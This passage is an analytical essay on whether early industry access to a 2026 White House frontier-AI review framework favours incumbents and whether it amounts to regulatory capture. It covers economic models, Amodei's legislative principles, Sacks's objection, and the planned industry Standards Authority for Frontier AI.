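In AI, checking each customer's identity would add to marginal cost. A secure test facility is mostly a fixed cost, like the $5 million above, so it gives small companies that stay in business no reason to supply less. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a company can still profit from raising fixed costs if this makes a rival leave the market or stay out, even when the company's own fixed costs rise by as much or more.

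Suppose three identical companies each earn $9 million before fixed costs of $6 million, leaving each with $3 million. A new standard raises the fixed costs to $10 million. All three would now lose money, so one leaves. If the remaining two then earn $16 million each before fixed costs, each keeps $6 million, twice as much as before. The company that leaves is likely to be the one with the least money in reserve, even if it makes the best product.

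These models explain why a company might want a costly rule. They don't show that any frontier developer wanted the August framework for this reason. A company with that motive would benefit from reading a draft early, because it could see how the draft divides the costs and suggest a different division.

### Why the August framework is a poor fit

The framework seems to divide the costs the other way. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the framework exempts open-weight models made by American companies and is most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the leaders' costs rise while their exempt rivals' costs stay the same. The leaders then have no reason to expect a higher price, and each review gives the rivals up to 30 days to catch up.

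Staying outside a rule has helped challengers before. When the Federal Reserve wrote its rules on debit card networks, Visa and Mastercard argued that the rules should also cover competitors with a different business model. The Fed decided that American Express, PayPal and LevelUp did not run debit card networks, so the price limits did not apply to them. Libgober thought the outcome was good for the challengers and arguably for competition.

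Contact with officials didn't protect the leading AI companies from trouble in June either. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic gave the government an early look at its model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, but the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it anyway. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described an industry "reeling" from the administration's change of course and reported that some in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation.

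All this counts heavily against the idea that the framework protects incumbents by raising their rivals' costs, though it doesn't rule out other advantages. The leaders may have reduced the burden they face, as the change from 90 days to 30 suggests. They could also gain if customers come to see a government review as a sign of quality, because higher demand could offset the added cost. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. If they can't, they can't earn the same sign of approval. So far, though, no large buyer is publicly known to require a review.

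The exemption benefits some of the largest companies in the industry as well as small ones. Rigsby reports in *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models* that Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Dell were among the 25 companies that urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models.

### What excluded builders can still lose

A smaller developer of closed models is probably in the worst position if its next model may be near the threshold. It can't use the exemption for open models, and it may not have read the terms. Ramkumar's sources said the framework applies to models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, but developers and the White House could interpret that standard differently. They thought Meta and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, might not have to submit their models. If companies of that size can't be sure whether they're covered, a startup has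 little chance of working it out alone.

The startup can ask officials whether its model is covered, but it may do so late because it doesn't know how much preparation a review requires. It could also release the model without asking. Ramkumar reported that industry executives consider skipping the review risky, especially if someone raises safety concerns afterward. A developer that has read the framework can judge that risk better.

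Developers of open-weight models face less trouble for now, but Mitchell reported that officials told companies in August they were considering ending the exemption. If they end it, developers that never saw the text will have to prepare from the beginning, while Nvidia and Meta will already know how the review works. An open-weight developer might also need different terms, since it can't release its weights in stages and then take them back.

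Foreign developers may gain more than they lose. Ramkumar described the framework as covering closed models from American companies, so a European developer would avoid the review, but might also be unable to get one if American customers started asking for it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that limits on American releases could help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the treatment of open models could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

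Businesses that build on someone else's model depend on a release date they don't control. Reading a draft early could help them plan for a delay or arrange a second supplier. Being selected as a trusted partner would help much more, since a partner could start building with a new model while its competitors waited. The June order directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, but it included no similar provision for ordinary software companies.

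### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

There is little direct evidence that early access to a safety standard has helped or harmed any particular AI company. Semafor reported that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations, but this doesn't show how their exclusion affected them. The headline of Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, stated the advantage as fact, but the article attributed the argument to the coalition that wanted the framework published. That coalition, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation, gave no figures in its letter and named no company that had lost a customer or delayed a product.

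The Center for American Progress warned that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, but it did not say that this had happened.

The export controls in June are the clearest case of harm to a business. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, according to HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not separate American users from others, so it shut off the affected models worldwide. The department let some vetted users back into Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

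Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the order, alleging that its Canadian teams had lost access to the models and that this had significantly affected its business. No court is known to have tested that claim. Early access to a draft would not have prevented the loss, because the framework did not exist yet and the government acted under export control powers that it could use without notice. Legion's case is better evidence of the harm from having no predictable rules than of the harm from letting some companies read the rules first.

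There is just as little evidence that companies benefit from reading a draft early. OpenAI waited 13 days between its limited and broad launches of GPT-5.6, but nobody has published a comparable figure for a company that had not been talking to the government. The government has not released a list of the models it has reviewed since August, so outsiders can't compare delays between companies that read the framework and those that didn't.

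## When industry influence becomes regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns regulation away from the public interest for its own benefit. This is a more serious charge than gaining from an early look at a draft, which a company can do without capturing the officials who wrote it. Critics of the White House framework have warned of capture, and so has an adviser to the president while attacking Anthropic's call for stricter laws. The term is useful to either side only if it is defined so that a charge of capture could turn out to be false.

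### Stigler's theory

Economists usually trace the idea of regulatory capture to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese pointed out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

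Stigler thought industries wanted four things from government: subsidies, control over who enters the market, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Control over entry was often worth more than cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had allowed no new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

He argued that the public tolerates this because a bad rule costs each person too little to be worth fighting. A small group of producers has much more at stake per member and can organize more easily. It can lobby, fund campaigns and offer politicians jobs when they leave office, as ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, summarized the argument.

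Stigler's main test concerned the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from railroads. If railroads influenced the limits, states with short rail hauls should have had the strictest ones. Across 48 states, each additional 100 miles in the average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. States with more farm trucks and better roads also allowed heavier vehicles.

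These figures fit the theory, but they don't show that railroads caused the limits. Officials trying to protect the roads would also have tied the limits to road quality. Stigler had more direct evidence from Texas and Louisiana, where the limit depended on whether a truck competed with the trains, a distinction that is hard to explain by road safety. A truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

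Stigler wanted economists to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained and who lost. But nearly every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners will almost always find some. A later critique in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article.

### Why an official might hide what a company knows

Stigler said little about how capture works inside an agency. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models it with three parties: Congress, an agency and a regulated company. The company knows whether its costs are low. The agency sometimes finds proof that they are, which it can show Congress or hide but can't forge. If Congress sees no proof, it has to allow for high costs, and a company with low costs keeps the difference. The company will share some of that money with officials who hide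 the proof, perhaps through a well-paid job later.

The same reasoning works for a safety test. Suppose a developer gains G dollars if an official hides a bad result. Favors have to be disguised, so giving the official something worth $1 costs the developer 1 + λ dollars. The most the official can receive is then

G / (1 + λ)

If G is $10 million and λ is 1, the largest possible favor is $5 million. Congress could prevent the deal by paying the official at least $5 million for every bad result disclosed, which no legislature would do. It could also make the result matter less, for example by requiring a fixed waiting period whatever the test shows. If this cut G to $2 million, the largest possible favor would fall to $1 million. However, safe models would have to wait too.

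Laffont and Tirole reached a similar conclusion about companies whose costs the government helps to cover. The threat of capture leads Congress to reduce what interest groups have at stake, even though this gives companies less reason to be efficient. Laffont and Tirole also found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from Congress knowing less than the industry does. This is because an official who can only hide evidence can help a company that wants it hidden, but not a group that wants it published.

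### A charge that can be false

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss thought scholars and journalists had become too quick to see capture. Their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) defines it as a process that consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

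Their definition leads to a three-part test. Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute. They should then show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

People who allege capture often rely on evidence that doesn't establish it. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of federal railroad regulation, because the regulators would come to see things the railroads' way. Writers have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss replied that it proves only that one interested observer expected capture. They also questioned the economist Kip Viscusi's account of a workplace standard for cotton dust.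 Viscusi noted that large companies stopped asking for changes once they complied, and presumed they wanted to keep newcomers out. Inertia or public support for the standard could also explain their silence.

The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that one could define it by the purposes Congress has written into law and the courts have upheld. That helps little with frontier AI because the main federal text is an executive order. A critic of an AI standard therefore has to propose and defend a measure of the public interest, such as whether the standard prevents more harm than it causes through delay and lost competition.

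Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a rule written without industry pressure would bring the public $100 million in net benefits. If pressure reduces this to $60 million, Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak, because the public is still better off with the rule. If the net benefit falls to minus $10 million, the capture is strong, and repealing or replacing the rule makes sense. They expected weak capture to be fairly common. In the book's conclusion, they wrote that there was no longer compelling evidence for the more extreme diagnoses.

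Capture is easy to confuse with ordinary influence. If officials plan a 60-day review of new AI models and then agree to a company's request to shorten it to 30 days, that could be either.

| | What the company knew and did | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying alone | Asked for 30 days because it wanted to launch sooner | Depends on why officials agreed |
| Honest persuasion | Showed, correctly, that testers can finish in 30 days | Better off, since safe models arrive sooner |
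| Shared error | Believed 30 days was enough, as officials did, and was wrong | Worse off, but nobody intended it |
| Capture | Knew that serious tests take 60 days and hid it, as part of a pattern | Worse off, to the company's benefit |

An outsider who compares the two drafts sees the same edit in every row. To tell the rows apart, the outsider would need evidence of how long the tests need and what the company knew at the time, and public records usually contain neither.

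The intent requirement causes the most trouble. If a company sincerely believes that a rule that suits it also suits everyone else, its influence does not count as capture under this definition, however bad the rule is. Carpenter and Moss accepted that they would miss some real cases because they thought false alarms were much more common.

### How capture could happen, and what would reveal it

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says regulatory capture is more likely when innovation is rapid, the industry knows more than its regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few companies. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. This does not show that capture has happened, though, and each way an industry might capture its regulators would leave different evidence.

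A developer can control what officials know by reporting only its reassuring test results. To detect this, an investigator would compare what the company reported to the government with the internal results it had at the time. Independent testers could also repeat the tests. A difference would not prove selective reporting if the company found the problem only after it reported.

A company can also overwhelm officials with detail. The law professor Wendy Wagner called this "information capture" in a 2010 article. In a binding rulemaking, officials have to work through every significant comment, so companies have no reason to be brief. Groups with small staffs can't keep up and drop out. The sign of information capture is a record that grows longer and more technical while the number of participants from outside the industry falls. This should be less of a problem for voluntary AI standards,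 because officials have no legal duty to answer comments and can stop reading them.

Regulators can come to share an industry's outlook without being pressured, as the law professor James Kwak described in a chapter on the 2008 financial crisis in Carpenter and Moss's book. They are more likely to accept a view from people they identify with, consider higher in status, or know socially. Researchers could look for this effect by giving officials the same argument with and without a famous company's name on it, to see whether the name changes their answers. Kwak's mechanism does not fit neatly with Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent by the industry, because a company can benefit from its prestige without intending to.

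Staff who move between government and industry bring expertise, but officials may go easy on a future employer. In a 2018 study of American patent examiners, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the companies that later hired them. A similar study of AI officials would compare how they treated their later employers with how they treated other developers of similar models. There are currently too few officials and published decisions to do this.

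Finally, companies can pay for the research that officials rely on. In a 2017 review for the Cochrane medical research network, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that manufacturer-funded drug and device studies were about a third more likely than other studies to reach favorable conclusions. This can happen without anyone falsifying results, because a funder can choose which questions to pay for. For AI, one could compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers who evaluate the same safeguard, provided they disclose their funding.

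### What studies of other agencies can prove

The best-known study of comments on proposed rules is by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee. They compared the requests in almost 1,700 comments, sent between 1994 and 2001, with the changes four federal agencies made to more than 30 rules between the proposal and the final text. The agencies tended to move toward what businesses asked for, but did not appear to do so for other commenters.

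This is good evidence of a pattern, but weaker evidence that the comments caused it. Businesses may have given officials better information, or may have asked for changes that officials already favored. The study also doesn't measure the public interest, so it can't show whether rules that moved toward what businesses wanted became better or worse.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) describes a study by Love, who analyzed 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies often acknowledged comments without acting on them. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups whose requests they rejected, which Love interpreted as a way to build a record that would survive in court. A company's name in an agency's explanation is therefore poor evidence that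 the company got what it wanted.

Contacts before a proposal are harder to study because agencies often keep no public list of them. In a 2011 study, Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters found records for 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. Industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with the agency about each rule before it was proposed, while public interest groups had fewer than one. Industry also sent roughly four-fifths of the later comments, and most of the significant changes the agency then made weakened the rules.

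The imbalance is large enough to be hard to dismiss. Some of it is innocent, because the agency needed data about factories from the people who ran them. The researchers could trace changes only after the proposal was public, when there were two texts to compare. They could count the earlier contacts but not measure how those contacts affected the proposal as it was being written. The problem is worse for the White House framework, because outsiders have neither a draft nor a final text.

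Kimberly Krawiec found much the same imbalance in finance. The Volcker Rule limits banks' trading on their own account, and after Congress passed it in 2010, several agencies published logs of their meetings about how to carry it out. Krawiec found that banks, their trade groups and their lawyers accounted for about 93 percent of the meetings logged up to the formal proposal in October 2011. The public sent thousands of letters at an early stage, but more than nine in ten were copies of a form letter. Her study can't show how the banks' meetings affected the rule, because the logs contain little about what people asked for and nothing about what officials would have written without those meetings.

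Libgober's work on Federal Reserve meetings went further by estimating what companies gained, but it couldn't establish cause either. None of these studies meets Carpenter and Moss's full test. That isn't surprising, since they doubted there was complete proof of what the industry did to bring about even the most famous American example, the Civil Aeronautics Board's protection of established airlines.

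### Evidence about AI

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. The table shows how many experts mentioned each of the most common ways companies gain influence.

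| Means of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Status and shared culture | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These counts reflect the opinions of a small group that the researchers selected. Investigators can use them to decide where to look, but not to estimate how often these forms of influence work. Agenda-setting came first, which is striking because it happens before there is a draft to compare with anything.

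The number of companies lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 458 in 2023 to 648 in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money. This count measures lobbying effort rather than influence, and many of those companies use AI rather than build it, so they may well have wanted opposing policies.

In the largest recent study of comments, Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators with information. They collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI dockets, most of which were requests for information or similar notices, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited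 research articles at about eight times the business rate.

That conclusion seems right about citations, but the study is not a strong test of Wagner's theory. The researchers held length constant, so they would not detect a company that overwhelmed officials by writing more. They also removed attachments to the comments, such as reports, where such a company might put its detail. And they did not look at whether officials changed anything in response.

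The researchers also found that trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of individual companies, so companies may be leaving the formal argument to the groups that represent them. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of the citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and the researchers presented the result as a lead for further work. Businesses were no more likely than other organizations to cite themselves, although the researchers had expected the opposite based on studies of public health.

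Comments are also the part of the process that companies know everyone can read. Tran and colleagues point out that industry has large advantages over other groups in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. A company that can make a good argument in a White House meeting may not cite evidence for it in a written comment.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's charge

The most prominent recent accusation of capture concerns a request for more regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, set out five principles for a federal law on frontier AI. Two days later, the Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported the reaction. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture".

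Amodei wants companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. He wants government agencies, or outside organizations they license, to test the models. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Amodei would let the government block both commercial releases and internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

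"These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote, but he argued that they would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses now use. His argument follows the economic theory of raising rivals' fixed costs, and the concern is reasonable.

The strength of Sacks's objection depends on which models the law would cover. He has objected to the threshold in a bill that Anthropic drafted, which is 10²⁵ floating-point operations of computing used in training. Leading models now use about 10²⁷, 100 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A law with the lower threshold could cover companies far behind the frontier, and more of them as computing gets cheaper. A threshold near 10²⁷ would presumably exempt most of the small custom models Sacks described, which would make his objection much weaker. Safety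 advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

Carpenter and Moss's test first requires an account of the public interest. In Amodei's account, no one should rely on companies to regulate themselves, because a single careless company could put the public at risk. Evidence could weaken this argument, for example if outside testers kept finding nothing that the companies' own tests had missed. Sacks seems to measure the public interest by competition and the supply of cheap, specialized models. Neither has quantified the harms or the costs, so their exchange doesn't show which policy would leave the public better off.

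The charge more clearly fails the next part of the test, which requires a shift in policy. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The regulator that the proposal is supposed to have captured doesn't exist yet. At most, Sacks is predicting that such a law would serve Anthropic at the public's expense. To prove that later, he would need to show which clauses came from the company and what Congress would have written without them.

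Anthropic has published the proposals and promoted a bill, but its intent is harder to judge. After the September essay, Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has an obvious motive to keep things as they are. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of regulatory capture.

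Some details fit poorly with that motive. A company seeking protection would normally want a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits if it complied. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that federal law should mostly set minimum standards that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model from November to January, giving up some of its lead.

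None of this rules out self-interest, because the plan might still hurt rivals more than it hurts Anthropic. The waiting period should help rivals, who could use the 60 to 90 days to catch up. A limit on the pace of the whole industry is more suspect. It would keep today's leader ahead for as long as it lasted if it held every company to the same rate of improvement, though rivals could close the gap if it applied only to the most capable models. Amodei's outline doesn't specify which kind of limit it means, and a legislator worried about capture should probably ask about that first.

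On the evidence so far, Sacks has identified a possible motive and a possible harm, which falls well short of showing capture. He may still be right that a badly written law would hurt small companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts how the economist Sam Peltzman made this point about other industries. Drug-safety requirements and the bank reforms of 2010 may have done good on balance, but large firms could handle the cost much better than small ones, and many smaller banks disappeared. The obvious remedy is to change which companies the law covers. Carpenter and Moss complained that people who allege capture tend to demand that the government scrap a rule that it could fix.

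### When industry makes rules weaker

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about AI companies getting weak rules or none, which is different from the capture Sacks described. Carpenter has called the kind they feared "corrosive" capture, to distinguish it from Stigler's kind, in which companies want strong rules that keep competitors out.

The technology industry's record gives some support to their view. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, describes the industry as "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for rules against competitors in recent decades. That weakens the case for Stigler's kind of capture but doesn't rule out the corrosive kind. In Europe, the drafters of the code of practice loosened the rules on outside assessment for one draft after developers objected, then tightened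 them again.

Sacks's own position deserves the same scrutiny as Amodei's. In September he argued that developers were responsible for making sure their technology was safe and that fears of AI were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Any company that dislikes outside testing benefits from that policy, but to call it capture, a critic would have to show that companies brought it about. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration opposes regulation on ideological grounds and would veto whatever Congress passed. If he is right, companies that want fewer rules are getting them without regulatory capture.

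The cut in the government's review period from 90 days to 30 comes closer to meeting the test, because policy did shift and some industry officials had pressed for the change. But the case still lacks a reason to think that 90 days would have served the public better, and evidence that the president cut the period because companies asked. If testers turn out to need more than 30 days, that would help show that the longer period was better for the public.

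A company's request for regulation can also produce weak rules if the standards it proposes are too low. Mowshowitz, a writer who wants much stricter limits on AI, agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability but called the best practices that Anthropic recommends to others "woefully inadequate". To a critic like Mowshowitz, the danger is that Congress will adopt a leading developer's existing practices and consider the matter settled. Legislators could check for this by asking which of the five principles would require Anthropic to change its practices. Anthropic already has evaluators working inside the company. It also waits 14 days before letting a new model work on improving later ones, so a 60-day wait would be a real change.

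### Control by the president's staff

A regulator can also serve the president's interests at the public's expense. Carpenter and Moss's definition doesn't cover this, because the industry isn't directing the regulator. For a company waiting to release a model, the result may feel much like industry capture. Officials with broad discretion could quickly approve a model from a company that supports the president and keep a critic's model under review.

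To detect this, an investigator would compare how long officials held similar models from different developers and check whether the differences followed the test results or the companies' relations with the White House. Nobody outside the government can make that comparison yet.

Amodei's plan would give the government more power of this kind, since officials could block a model outright. He tries to limit the danger by requiring a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The August framework, by contrast, has no published procedure. But such a process works only if someone can enforce it, and a developer that needs approval for its next model may hesitate to sue.

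Political control and capture can also reinforce each other. If a company's release depends on the goodwill of a few officials, it has a strong reason to seek their favor, and officials can ask for something in return. Laffont and Tirole's remedy helps with both problems, because a fixed review period and published criteria leave officials with fewer favors to offer and less leverage over the company. Officials also lose some flexibility, which they will want when a model does something the criteria's writers did not foresee.

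## Standards that AI companies draft themselves

Officials wrote the August framework and independent experts wrote the European code, so companies could only ask for changes. In autumn 2026 the leading American developers began writing first drafts themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a private body to set safety standards, Meta's chief executive drafted a pledge that the president signed, and Anthropic wrote a bill and took it to Congress.

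### What the first author decides

Whoever writes the first draft of a standard chooses its definitions, and everyone else argues about the wording. A commenter who dislikes the definition of "frontier model" will usually suggest a different number or phrase. Someone who thinks the standard should cover companies instead of models has to ask for a new draft, which officials are much less likely to want. The drafter also chooses which options to include. If the draft doesn't mention review before release, commenters have no clause on it to strengthen.

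The drafter's choice of default, meaning what happens if nobody acts or the evidence is unclear, may matter even more. One law might let a developer release a model unless the government persuades a court to stop it. Another might forbid release until the developer persuades the court that the model is safe. If the evidence is too thin to persuade the court either way, the developer can release the model under the first law but not under the second.

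In 1978 the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how much power a proposer has when others can only accept or reject the proposal. Suppose no review of new models exists, officials want a 60-day review, and a developer wants 14 days. The officials will accept the developer's proposal of 14 days because it is closer to 60 than zero is. The table shows how the result changes with the starting point and with the officials' freedom to amend.

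| Who writes the text | What officials can do | Existing rule | Resulting review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | Anything | None | 60 days |
| Developer | Accept or reject | None | 14 days |
| Developer | Accept or reject | 30 days | 30 days |
| Developer | Amend, but won't bother over a gap of 20 days or less | None | 40 days |

The developer does best when the alternative is no rule, which is roughly the situation in US federal law on frontier AI. The last row is probably the most realistic, because officials and legislators can nearly always amend a text if they have the time and staff. An office with few experts will accept a larger gap.

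Studies of other industries fit this reasoning. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that American state legislators relied more on a business-backed group's model bills when they had fewer resources to develop policy themselves. Some legislators may have agreed with the bills anyway, so copying doesn't prove that the group changed their minds. In 2013 The New York Times used emails about the drafting of a House bill on derivatives trading to find that more than 70 of its 85 lines reflected Citigroup's recommendations.

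### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He wanted it to work like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that regulates American brokerage firms. Within a week the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported.

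The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, recounted reporting by The Information that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. Hadas Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, relayed that Zuckerberg had also advised the president against an industry standards body. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more. This in effect left the first draft to these three companies, which had also edited the August framework.

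The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun their discussions before Amodei's September call for companies to coordinate on testing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

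The companies have not published a draft standard, and most of what outsiders know about the plan comes from anonymous sources. The authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting incidents. It would also turn the companies' existing promises into specific practices and decide who is qualified to audit them. The working group had not settled whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI does some of this testing now, but 李 reported that some members doubted it had the resources.

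The authority would also write the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation. Under the early plans, Meta and many developers of open models would stay outside the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The founders would therefore mostly regulate themselves at first, which makes the plan hard to call an attack on competitors, but they would also decide when a competitor's model needs an evaluation. Some people in the industry worried that the authority could become a barrier to entry, and that open-model developers in particular would struggle to take part in writing the standards.

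The people being considered to run the organization had strong government connections, and included Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The companies had not approached everyone on the list. Respected advisers could improve the standards, but they would have little independence if the founders could replace them at will.

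### How FINRA differs

FINRA is a private organization, but it has legal authority that the three companies can't give themselves. In 1938, Congress authorized associations of brokers to regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

| | FINRA | The planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Can fine, suspend or expel firms under federal securities law | Not set out; without a statute, only what members agree to |
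| Membership | Thousands of firms; brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join | Three founders; terms for others undecided |
| Funding | Mainly fees from the firms it regulates | Not announced; presumably the founders |
| Government supervision | The SEC approves most rules and can overturn penalties | None planned |

Compulsory membership gives FINRA much of its strength. A brokerage can appeal a penalty, but it can't resign and continue selling securities to the public. An AI company could leave the Standards Authority and continue releasing models. If the three founders paid equal shares, the departure of one would also cost the authority a third of its budget. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that the reports did not set out any enforcement powers.

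FINRA also generally has to file proposed rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them and invites comments before deciding whether to approve them. Industry still writes the first draft, but outsiders can read it and raise objections with the SEC, which can reject it. Without government supervision, the Standards Authority would have no such process unless its founders added one.

Congress could give a private AI body legal powers later, but probably not without a government supervisor. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA, a private regulator of brokerages, from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine was likely to win its argument that the Constitution bars a private body from making such a decision without government review.

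Antitrust law gives excluded competitors some protection. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), steel companies had packed the annual meeting of a private fire-safety association to defeat a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Many state and local governments routinely adopted the association's electrical code as law, so the vote could keep plastic conduit out of buildings across the country. The Supreme Court held that the steel companies were not immune from an antitrust suit. A startup could use the same law to challenge an AI standard that its competitors had rigged, though proving the rigging could take years.

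Google's published policy is closer to the original model than the plan it has joined for a Standards Authority. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google proposed an industry-funded regulator that the government would supervise. Developers would certify their own compliance to this body before releasing a significantly more capable model. The planned Standards Authority keeps the industry's role but drops the government's. Its founders first sought federal oversight and were left with this plan after the White House order stalled.

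### The accord Zuckerberg drafted

Zuckerberg began thinking about an industry pledge during a White House state dinner, a source told Ashley Gold (2026) in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he pitched the pledge at that dinner, held for President Xi Jinping of China, and then drafted it. President Trump and six company leaders signed the result, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on 29 September. The process took about a week.

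Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI also signed. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event but did not sign. Public accounts don't show who else saw the draft, or whether officials or the other signatories changed it. The president posted the final text online the same day, so outsiders could at least read what the companies had promised, which they could not do with the August framework.

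Each company promises four layers of checks, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quoted at length:

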